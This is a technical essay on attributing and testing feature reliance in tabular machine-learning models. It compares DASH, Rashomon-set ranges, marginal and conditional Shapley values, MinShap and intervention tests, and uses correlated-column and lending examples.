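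DASH took 3.2 times as long as the single-model workflow in the simulation. That workflow trains 30 models to find the best one, so DASH takes much more than 3.2 times as long as training just one model.

How many models does an average need? In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues give a formula for two columns whose average scores differ by Δ. If σ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between their scores, then keeping the chance of the wrong order to 5% takes

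M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

models. Their general advice of at least 25 models is enough when Δ is at least a third of σ. For the largest perimeter and largest area in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120. For exact copies Δ is usually zero, and no number of models is enough.

They report that the order of perimeter and area stopped flipping at M = 50, but this is weak evidence because they had only 50 models in total, so there was only one average of 50 and no other to compare it with. The formula predicts that an average of 50 models would have the wrong order about 14% of the time.

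They also suggest estimating σ and Δ from a pilot run of five models, but the standard error of the estimated gap would then be 0.45σ, three times the true gap for this pair. The pilot therefore can't show whether a pair needs ten models or 120.

Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so a report needs a rule for calling them tied. Caraker and colleagues divide the difference between the averages by its standard error, σ/√M, and treat the columns as tied if the result is below 1.96. Close pairs therefore tend to be tied when M is small and separated when M is large, which is one reason to report M.

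A pair that passes this test can still change order when the model is retrained. The paper puts the flip rate of such pairs at about 2.5% or less, but its formula gives a higher rate. With 25 models and a test result of exactly 1.96, a single retrained model would have the opposite order 35% of the time. Passing the test is evidence about the order of the averages, and the order in an individual model may differ.

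DASH's main limitation is that it describes a family of models. If a bank's deployed model uses only a, and half of the retrained models use a′, DASH gives both columns similar scores. That is useful to a lender that retrains every month and wants reasons that will still hold next month, but less useful to an applicant. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could describe income and the debt-to-income ratio in a refusal letter as "jointly the primary risk factors". This may be true of the 25 models in the average, but the lender used only one model to refuse the applicant, and that model may not have used the ratio. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend also reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability.

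### Listing several sufficient subsets

For a single row, an analyst can list the alternative feature subsets that each reproduce the model's prediction to within a tolerance, instead of training a selector to return one subset. The analyst tests every subset of a given size, starting with the smallest, and stops after the first size at which any pass.

The test requires a predictor that accepts any subset of columns, such as EVAL-X. Forty columns have 102,091 subsets of at most four columns. Testing them all is manageable for one disputed application, but 10,000 applications would take about a billion tests. Allowing up to six columns raises the number per application to 4.6 million. A faster method starts from a selector's answer and tries replacing each selected column with each unselected one. With four of forty columns selected, this takes only 144 tests, but it misses any alternative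 that differs in two or more columns.

The list also depends on how the test fills in the hidden columns. Model 1 in the copied-column example reads a and never a′. In a row where a, a′ and c are all 1, both {a, c} and {a′, c} pass a test that uses an evaluator trained on real rows, because either pair is enough to infer the output of 0.9. If the analyst instead runs Model 1 itself and draws the hidden columns independently, {a, c} still gives 0.9, but {a′, c} gives an average of 0.5. This second test leaves out sets that a person could use to predict the output but that lack the columns Model 1 reads.

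Long lists of subsets need summarising. For the applicant who passed all ten tests when five were enough, "any five of the ten" is much easier to read than a list of all 252 five-test subsets.

### A range over all good models

Another option is to report how much any good model could rely on a column. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on the column within the Rashomon set. This set contains every model in a chosen class, such as all linear models, whose loss is within ε of a reference model's.

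Reliance here is a global measure. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines it as the change in a model's loss when random draws replace the column's values. Suppose the Rashomon set for the four-column table contains only Model 1, which reads a, and Model 2, which reads a′. Both are wrong in 10% of rows. Random draws increase the error by the following number of percentage points:

| Replaced columns | Model 1 | Model 2 | Range |
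|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| a′ | 0 | 20 | 0 to 20 |
| a and a′ together | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| b | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| c | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Every good model needs a column whose range has a high lower end, as with b and c, and a column whose range has a low upper end is unimportant to all of them. The ranges for a and a′ show that a good model can do without either one. A reader might wrongly conclude that it can do without both, but the line for the pair shows that it can't. *Variable Importance Clouds* avoids the same mistake by representing each model as one point that records its reliance on all the columns.

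Finding the two ends of the range is an optimisation problem whose difficulty depends on the class of models. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every near-optimal small tree, or a sample if there are too many, then calculates the reliance of each and takes the minimum and maximum. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) covers models that add up one curve per column. It finds the lower end with linear programming, which is fast, but the upper end needs a mixed-integer program, which is generally much slower. Forty columns take 80 optimisations, two per column. Nobody can list every good boosted-tree model or neural network, so the practical choice for these is a sample of retrained models, as in DASH.

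A sample can miss good models that the training procedure rarely or never produces. The range doesn't depend on the training procedure, so it can show that an accurate model need not use postcode, even if all 25 retrained models do. A larger tolerance ε admits more models, so it can widen the range but not narrow it.

*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) argues that a range shows which values are possible but doesn't estimate a column's importance. It instead computes a distribution by resampling the rows many times, finding the Rashomon set for each resample, and recording the share of models with each level of importance. The distribution could show that half of the good models don't use column a at all, which the range "0 to 20" doesn't show. But the search for the Rashomon set, which takes a lot of computation, must run once per resample, and the shares depend on which models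 are in the class.

### How Shapley values divide credit between copies

Shapley values give every column a share of the credit, so there is no need to choose between copies. But the shares depend on whether the calculation breaks the correlations between columns (the marginal version, in the terms of Sarpong and Commey) or keeps them (the conditional version).

A table has only two features, a and its exact copy a′, each equal to 1 in half of the rows and 0 in the rest. A model outputs 0.1 + 0.8a and never reads a′. When both features are 1, the output is 0.9. The average output is 0.5, so there is 0.4 of credit to divide between the features.

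With marginal sampling, revealing a raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9 whether or not a′ is known. Revealing a′ never changes the expected output, so column a gets 0.4 and a′ gets 0.

With conditional sampling, revealing a′ also raises the expected output to 0.9, because a equals 1 in every row where a′ does. The column revealed first gets the full 0.4, and the second gets 0. Each column comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.2, even though the model never uses a′.

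| What the model reads | Marginal: a | Marginal: a′ | Conditional: a | Conditional: a′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only a | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| only a′ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| the average of a and a′ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Marginal sampling distinguishes the three models, so an auditor should use it. Conditional sampling gives the same answer for all three, which makes it stable under retraining but uninformative about which copy the model reads. (The last line is also an exception to Sarpong and Commey's statement that the two kinds of Shapley value always differ when columns are dependent.)

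Near-copies of a feature get nearly equal conditional credit, but their order can still flip between models, as Caraker and colleagues prove for columns with equal effects. Each copy's credit also shrinks as more copies are added. With ten copies, each would get 0.04, and a reader looking for large contributions might overlook all of them. Adding up the credit within the group restores the 0.4.

### MinShap: keeping only what nothing else can replace

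*MinShap* measures how much a column improves the best possible prediction of the label when added to different sets of other columns, so it explains the data. A Shapley value would average these improvements, but MinShap takes the smallest one and drops the column if that improvement is zero.

The paper illustrates this with a chain in which X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and the outcome Y is X3 plus noise. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 add nothing. They still have positive Shapley values (0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for X3) because they help in orders where they come before X3. The smallest improvement in any order is 0 for X1, 0 for X2 and 1 for X3, so MinShap keeps only X3.

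This works if a column that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. The paper calls this null monotonicity and proves it under standard assumptions, one of which rules out effects that cancel exactly. The three-column table violates that assumption. Column c adds nothing on its own, so its smallest improvement is zero and MinShap drops it, even though predictions are much less accurate without it. The paper's simulations include switching columns like c, but those columns also shift the average outcome, so each carries some information on its own.

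MinShap also fails when columns are exact copies. It drops both a and a′, because neither adds anything once the other is known. In the four-column table, it would keep only b, which predicts the label with 70% accuracy. If the copies were grouped first, it would keep a and a′ but still drop c.

A wide table has too many column orders to check them all, so MinShap samples them. Suppose a column becomes redundant once eight others are known. A random order puts it after all eight with probability 1/9, so there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of 50 random orders does. With 20 columns, 50 orders require about 1,000 model fits.

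MinShap's selections were stable on real data in which no column was an exact copy of another. On a table of red wines, it chose the same columns in all five cross-validation folds. The columns chosen by leaving out one at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy overlapped less, with an average Jaccard index of 0.69 between folds. On California house prices, MinShap with a random forest kept only latitude, longitude and median income. These three columns gave a mean squared error of 0.346, compared with 0.320 for the larger set chosen by leaving columns out.

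### A report for one row

For correlated columns, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total contribution and how often the order within the group flips. For a single row, the total should be the sum of the signed contributions. If this month's debt contributes +0.20 and last month's contributes −0.19, together they raised the score by 0.01. Adding the absolute values would give 0.39 and make debt look like a major reason for the decision.

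A report based on a selector can give the group, the alternatives and the number of runs in a few sentences. Here is an invented example:

> The model gave this application a 0.81 probability of default. Analysts trained 30 selectors on the model's outputs, using different random seeds and a limit of two columns per row. The selector chose past bankruptcy and monthly income in 17 runs, past bankruptcy and yearly income in 12, and past bankruptcy and current debt in one. The two income columns have a correlation of 0.99, and bankruptcy with either one gives a probability within 0.02 of the model's, while bankruptcy with current debt gives 0.74. All 30 runs explain the same model, so they don't show which columns a retrained model would use. Nobody has yet tested which income column this model uses.

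## How can one test whether the model relies on a selected feature?

An analyst has to experiment on a bank's model to find out which of two income columns it uses. The analyst changes monthly income in an applicant's row, keeps yearly income and every other column the same, and runs the same trained model again. If the output changes, the model by definition relies on monthly income for this applicant.

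The experiment separates the two models that no selector could tell apart. In the four-column table, a′ is an exact copy of a. Model 1 reads a and Model 2 reads a′, and they give the same output for every real row. These are the changes in output when c = 1:

| What the analyst flips | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | 0.8 | 0 |
| a′ alone | 0 | 0.8 |
| a and a′ together | 0.8 | 0.8 |

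In these rows, flipping *a* alone changes every prediction of Model 1 and none of Model 2's. In rows with *c* = 0, flipping *a* changes neither model's prediction, so the analyst has to run the test on the row the claim is about.

Testing a column with many possible values takes several trials. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) made 20 copies of a row and varied one column evenly around its original value, by up to 10% of that column's range in the dataset. They counted the model as sensitive to the column if its output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. By that standard, about a fifth of the comparison cases count as sensitive even if the model barely responds to any column, so an auditor would do better with a fixed threshold, such as five percentage points of predicted risk. A 10% change can also be too small to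 reveal that a tree model relies on a column, because the model's output stays the same until a value crosses a split.

If changing a column's value in a row changes the output, the model relies on that column, but if the output stays the same for 20 replacement values, this proves only that those 20 values make no difference. Changing one column at a time can also miss a column that matters in combination with another. For example, if a model refuses applicants who have either a bankruptcy or arrears, an applicant with both is still refused after either one is cleared, and only changing both columns reverses the decision. Forty columns form 780 pairs, so it is feasible to test every pair for one disputed row.

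The test requires rerunning the whole model, including any part that chooses columns or looks up similar rows. If the analyst held LSPIN's gates fixed, for example, a column with a closed gate would always seem to have no effect.

### Can SHAP values replace the experiment?

SHAP, at least in its marginal version, also runs the model on altered rows, which breaks the correlations between columns. But each score is an average over many alterations, so it can mislead about whether changing a feature in a particular row changes the output. For the midlands applicant, the region's SHAP value is zero because the prediction of 0.5 equals the average prediction, yet moving the applicant north changes the output. In the three-column table, b's SHAP value has a magnitude of 0.10 when c = 1, yet flipping b in such a row doesn't change the output.

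Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the row's prediction and the average prediction. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per column, each column's score depends only on its own function. For any two ways the output could respond to a column near the row, such as staying flat or rising, a rich enough class of models contains one model of each kind with the same score for that column. A rule that uses only the score cannot distinguish these two models, so in the worst case it does no better than guessing.

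The worst case might be rare among models that people train, so the paper also reports tests of neural networks on eight datasets. SHAP performed close to random guessing, both at identifying columns that affected the output and at predicting whether raising a column would raise it. On simple tabular data, LIME and plain gradients could do better. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where SHAP does show which columns matter.

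Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew a conclusion the theorem rules out, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. A nonzero marginal Shapley value, if calculated exactly, does show that the model responds to the column for some combination of the other columns' values, but that combination may not be the one in the row being explained.

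### The objection that such rows never occur

In the four-column table, a and a′ have the same value in every real row, so the test that separates the two models uses rows that cannot occur. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland raise this objection to marginal Shapley values in risk management, arguing that running a model on inputs that never occur in the data can give highly correlated columns implausibly large scores.

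Testing on impossible rows can still be defended because the question is about the model, which produces an output for those rows too. Chen and colleagues call this kind of explanation "true to the model", as opposed to "true to the data", and connect it to the Dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any column that can never change the model's output. Impossible rows can also become possible. If the bank's supplier stops updating yearly income, the two income columns will start to disagree, and a model that uses one will behave differently from a model that uses the other.

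I think the reply is convincing about whether the model reads a column, but less so about how much the column matters. A neural network has not been trained on very heavy people with tiny waists, so a large change in its output there may only reflect how it happens to extrapolate. It therefore helps to report also how much the output changes when linked columns move together. In the table above, flipping a and a′ together produces a realistic row and shows that both models rely on the pair.

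Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise that calculates marginal Shapley values using only realistic rows. This can't distinguish Model 1 from Model 2, because they give the same output on every realistic row. Chen and colleagues suggest re-expressing the columns as independent underlying factors, which an analyst could change without creating impossible rows. In the four-column table, a and a′ would become a single factor, so the analyst still couldn't tell which of the two columns the model uses.

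Explanations that are true to the data are still useful to an auditor. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can depend on a sensitive attribute through correlated columns, even if its developers deliberately left that attribute out. Changing the omitted attribute can't affect the output, so an intervention on it doesn't reveal the connection, but a conditional Shapley value or a simple table of correlations can.

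### Removing a column and retraining

Another common test removes a column from the table, trains a new model, and measures how much worse it predicts. If the analyst removes column a from the four-column table, the new model can use a′ and is still right 90% of the time. Accuracy also stays the same if the analyst removes a′ instead. The result doesn't depend on whether the bank uses Model 1 or Model 2, because the test uses neither model.

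The blogger mindfulmodeler, in *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, contrasts this test, called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), with permutation importance, which shuffles a column's values and runs the same fixed model on the result. Because LOCO compares two different models, it measures whether the column adds information that the other columns lack, which is a property of the data. ROAR, which retrains after removing the selected features, has the same limitation. Retraining also adds noise, since Caraker and colleagues found that correlated columns often swap ranks between retrained models.

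### Tests with known answers

Before trusting a selector on a bank's model, an analyst can try it on a case where the right answer is known. The easiest way to build one is to add a column of random numbers to the data before training. A selector that often picks this column explains the data poorly, but it may still be right about the model, because a flexible model trained on few rows can learn to use noise.

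A cleaner test is to give the selector a column that was added after the model was trained. The model never receives this column, so selecting it is always wrong as an explanation of the model. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test with body mass index, which their model had no access to. The hardest version uses an exact copy of a column the model receives, because a selector trained only on real rows cannot distinguish the copy from the original.

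A planted shortcut tests whether the selector leaves out a column the model uses. The analyst adds a column that matches the label in, say, 95% of the training rows, then trains the model. The model may not learn to use the column, so the analyst flips its value in each test row and records where the prediction changes. In those rows the prediction depends on the shortcut, so the selector should list it.

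In synthetic benchmarks such as Yoon's, the formula that generated the labels is known, but a trained model may use columns that aren't in it. Yang and colleagues reported accuracy beside the F1 score for the selected columns, and the two often diverge. XGBoost was 93% accurate on E1 with an F1 of 0.53, the score for selecting all 11 columns in every row. On E3, L2X was 87% accurate with an F1 of only 0.25, and encoding is one possible reason.

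A correct report of the features a model uses can get a low F1. INVASE scored 0.67 on E4, the same score as selecting all four informative columns in every row. Only two of them count as correct in each row, although a model may well use the other two to identify the group. An analyst can avoid this problem by writing the model by hand, as with Model 1, so that the code is the answer key, but handwritten models are much simpler than trained ones.

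### How well did TICL3's explanations do?

Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL3, which builds a linear rule for each row, with several measures. The first was F1 on noisy versions of E1 to E4. Each method ranked the columns and could select as many as the answer key contained. They compared TICL3 with MAPLE, which also fits a local linear rule, and with LIME applied to the foundation model TabICLv2. The last line is the expected score for picking the same number of columns at random:

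| Method | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICL3 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MAPLE | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| LIME on TabICLv2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Random picks | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

TICL3 had the best average among the models interpretable by design, but it scored only ten points above chance on E3, where MAPLE was at chance. LIME's higher scores don't show that it would explain TICL3 better, because LIME was explaining a different model.

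The measure also misses part of how TICL3 works. In E1 to E3, X11 decides which rule applies, so the answer key always includes it. But Eisenberg and colleagues note that X11 may get a small coefficient if all the similar rows that TICL3 retrieves follow the same rule. Its influence would then come through the choice of similar rows.

For real data, they used 50 rows from each of ten datasets and applied every method to the same TICL3 predictor:

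| Method | Deletion monotonicity | Agreement with the model's class | Agreement with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICL3 | 0.470 | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| LIME | 0.449 | 81.3% | 60.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.384 | 70.8% | 55.5% |
| L2X | 0.441 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| INVASE | 0.458 | 51.4% | 49.5% |
| REAL-X | 0.534 | 50.0% | 47.6% |

Deletion monotonicity comes closest to a test of reliance. Eisenberg and colleagues replaced up to ten columns with their averages, one after another from the top-ranked column down, and reran the whole predictor each time. The score is the rank correlation between the number of columns replaced and the total drop in the probability of the predicted class.

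A rank correlation does not measure the size of the drop. Total drops of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 after one, two and three replacements give a score of 1. Drops of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38 give −1, even though replacing the top-ranked column alone caused a drop of 0.40. If the total drop is the same at every step, the correlation is undefined, and Eisenberg and colleagues leave the row out. This happens when the first replacement has all the effect, but also when no replacement has any, so a method's score excludes some complete failures.

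The other two measures assess how useful the selected columns are. For each row, the researchers kept up to ten top-ranked columns and replaced the rest with their averages. They trained a simple linear classifier to reproduce TICL3's predicted class from these masked rows, and separately checked whether clusters of masked rows matched the true labels. TICL3 came first on both measures, while REAL-X, the best method on deletion, came last.

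Because each row has its own mask, the classifier can learn from which columns are visible as well as from their values, and either could produce high agreement with the model's class. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't run a control that trains the same classifier on only the ones and zeros of the masks. This control would be especially informative here because TICL3 ranks columns by how strongly they support the predicted class, so its choice of columns depends on that class. The versions of L2X, INVASE and REAL-X in this test don't rank columns for a particular class, which may explain part of the gap between 89% and about 50%.

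A less accurate model can also score better on these tests. Removing TICL3's local correction made its predictions much worse, but raised deletion monotonicity from 0.530 to 0.610 and agreement with the model's class from 88.8% to 95.4%. (The starting scores differ slightly from the table because they cover more rows.) A single linear rule for all rows is easier to explain, so these scores partly measure how simple the model is.

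### Removing and replacing columns in molecular data

In *Feature Selection for Tabular Foundation Models*, Yao and Duran-Frigola (2026) tested individual columns in a table of molecules. They used TabPFN to predict the outcome of a laboratory test, or assay, from as few as 16 labelled molecules. They gave it 11 chemical descriptors and five selected columns, each containing a random forest's predictions for a different assay. They then removed one of the five selected columns, gave TabPFN the remaining 15 columns for the same labelled molecules, and measured the change in AUC.

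Removing the column made little difference on average in a sample of 24 pairings of a column with an assay. Keeping it changed the AUC by an average of −0.33, +0.11, +0.18 and −0.06 percentage points with 16, 32, 64 and 128 labelled molecules, respectively. Only the drop with 16 molecules was clearly different from zero. But the averages include many zeros, because the selector hadn't chosen the column in 59 of the 96 combinations of pairing and sample size.

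Removing a column also makes the table narrower, which could affect TabPFN whatever the column contains. In three illustrative cases, the researchers therefore replaced the column with one of 20 randomly chosen alternatives, and repeated this for four samples of labelled molecules:

| Column and assay | Gain over removal | Average gain over replacement | Replacements that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
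| MC4 receptor, for TRPV3 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 31 of 80 |
| Hepatitis C protease, for JAK2 | 0.65 | 1.81 | 15 of 80 |
| Fungal enzyme DHFR, for IRAK4 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 41 of 80 |

In the replacement test, a random column provided 0.47 points of the 0.74-point MC4 gain, so nearly two thirds of the gain was not specific to MC4. The hepatitis C column has better support, because random columns in its place made predictions worse than having no fifth column. For the fungal enzyme, about half of the random replacements did better than the original column.

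These are still tests of the data, because TabPFN's predictions depend on the labelled rows it receives, and removing a column from those rows creates a different predictor. To test whether the model relies on a feature, the analyst would leave the labelled molecules as they were and change that feature's value only for the new molecule.

Yao and Duran-Frigola also show why a column can help a model even if it doesn't predict the label on its own. Suppose a blood marker is higher in sick patients but also varies with hydration, which is unrelated to the disease. A model given both can subtract the effect of hydration from the marker. If the marker's average gap between sick and healthy patients is 2, its variance from hydration is 3 and its remaining variance is 1, their formula gives an AUC of 0.76 for the marker alone and 0.92 for the marker with hydration. Someone who looked only for columns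 correlated with the disease would dismiss hydration, even though changing it would change the model's prediction.

### ExplainerPFN: SHAP values without the model

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, estimate SHAP values without running the model. Their network, ExplainerPFN, receives only a table of rows and the model's prediction for each row. For each artificial table in its training data, they trained a small neural network, calculated that network's SHAP values, and trained ExplainerPFN to predict those values from the rows and the small network's predictions.

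They then compared its estimates with the SHAP values of two models on each of 11 real datasets. BA is a table for detecting forged banknotes, AB describes abalone shellfish, and the other codes are the paper's own. The scores are correlations:

| Dataset | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| BA | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| HP | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| HE | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| HD | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CC | 0.48 | 0.53 |
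| AN | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| EC | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| TH | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| AB | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| GC | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| FL | 0.10 | 0.06 |

On the banknote data, a correlation of 0.90 means that estimates made without the model account for about 80% of the variation in the random forest's SHAP values. So most of the information in a SHAP report on that forest follows from the rows and the predictions, and would probably be much the same for any ordinary model with similar predictions. The report still partly reflects the model, because the predictions come from it.

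High agreement also doesn't show that ExplainerPFN can identify which columns the model reads. It receives identical rows and predictions for Model 1 and Model 2, so it has no basis for explaining them differently. In the simpler table with only a and its copy a′, a model that reads only a has marginal SHAP values of ±0.4 for a and always 0 for a′. An explainer that splits the credit equally would estimate ±0.2 for both. Over all rows and columns, the correlation between these estimates and the true values is 0.71, higher than ExplainerPFN's score on ten of the 11 datasets. The estimates would correlate equally well with the SHAP values of a model that reads only a′.

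Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the SHAP values may depend on details of the model or ExplainerPFN may be estimating them badly. Fonseca and Stoyanovich found that ExplainerPFN does worse on tables with more columns and often gets the sizes of the scores wrong. A little access to the model can improve the estimates a lot. On EC, a method given ten of the random forest's real SHAP explanations reached a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.40 for ExplainerPFN.

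The ExplainerPFN paper acknowledges that the model can't be identified from the information the method uses, and describes its target as "true to the data". It recommends ExplainerPFN mainly for triage, a first look at which cases deserve attention, and warns against using the estimates as evidence of compliance. That warning matters for one of the paper's motivating examples, checking whether a lender's model uses race, because if another column closely tracks race, ExplainerPFN can't reliably tell which of the two the model uses.

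### Checking one claim

Suppose a selector picks monthly income for an applicant, and someone concludes that the bank's model relied on it. With forty columns, the checks could go in this order:

1. State the claim so that it can fail. For example, "Changing this applicant's monthly income alone can change the predicted risk of default by at least five percentage points."
2. Run the model on 20 copies of the row with different monthly incomes. If the prediction changes by five points in any of them, the claim is true.
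3. Do the same for the other 39 columns, which takes 780 more predictions. If a column that the selector left out has a larger effect, the selection is not a full list of what the model relied on.
4. Change monthly and yearly income together, keeping them consistent, in another 20 copies. This shows whether the effect also appears in realistic rows.
5. If step 2 found nothing, change monthly income together with each other column in turn. Trying five values of each takes 975 predictions.
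6. If the claim is about applicants in general, repeat step 2 for a random sample. If the claim fails for all 200 sampled applicants, it probably holds for less than 1.5% of applicants.

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X can add a check for encoding, but they can't replace step 2 because neither runs the bank's model on altered rows.

For most models, these predictions take almost no time. Tabular foundation models need almost no training on a new table, but they are slow to predict. On a laptop, mindfulmodeler calculated permutation importance for one of them, TabICL, with 700 training rows and 300 test rows. The calculation needed 26 predictions per test row, or 7,800 in total, and took 104 seconds, which is about 13 milliseconds per prediction. At that rate, the 820 predictions in steps 2 to 4 would take about 11 seconds.

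That estimate assumes the analyst sends the altered rows to the model together. TabICL reprocesses the training rows in every call, and each call in the laptop test took about four seconds, so sending 820 rows one at a time could take up to 55 minutes.

Retraining is unusually fast for models like TabICL, since it only takes another call with one column missing. In mindfulmodeler's test, LOCO took about as long as permutation importance for TabICL, but ten times as long for a random forest. That speed makes LOCO more attractive, but it still compares two different predictors.

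The direct test can also be much faster than computing a full set of attribution scores. On a data-centre GPU, Eisenberg and colleagues needed 54 seconds per row to explain TICL3 with KernelSHAP and 15 seconds with LIME. TICL3 takes about 27 milliseconds per prediction, so the 20 predictions in step 2 would take about half a second.
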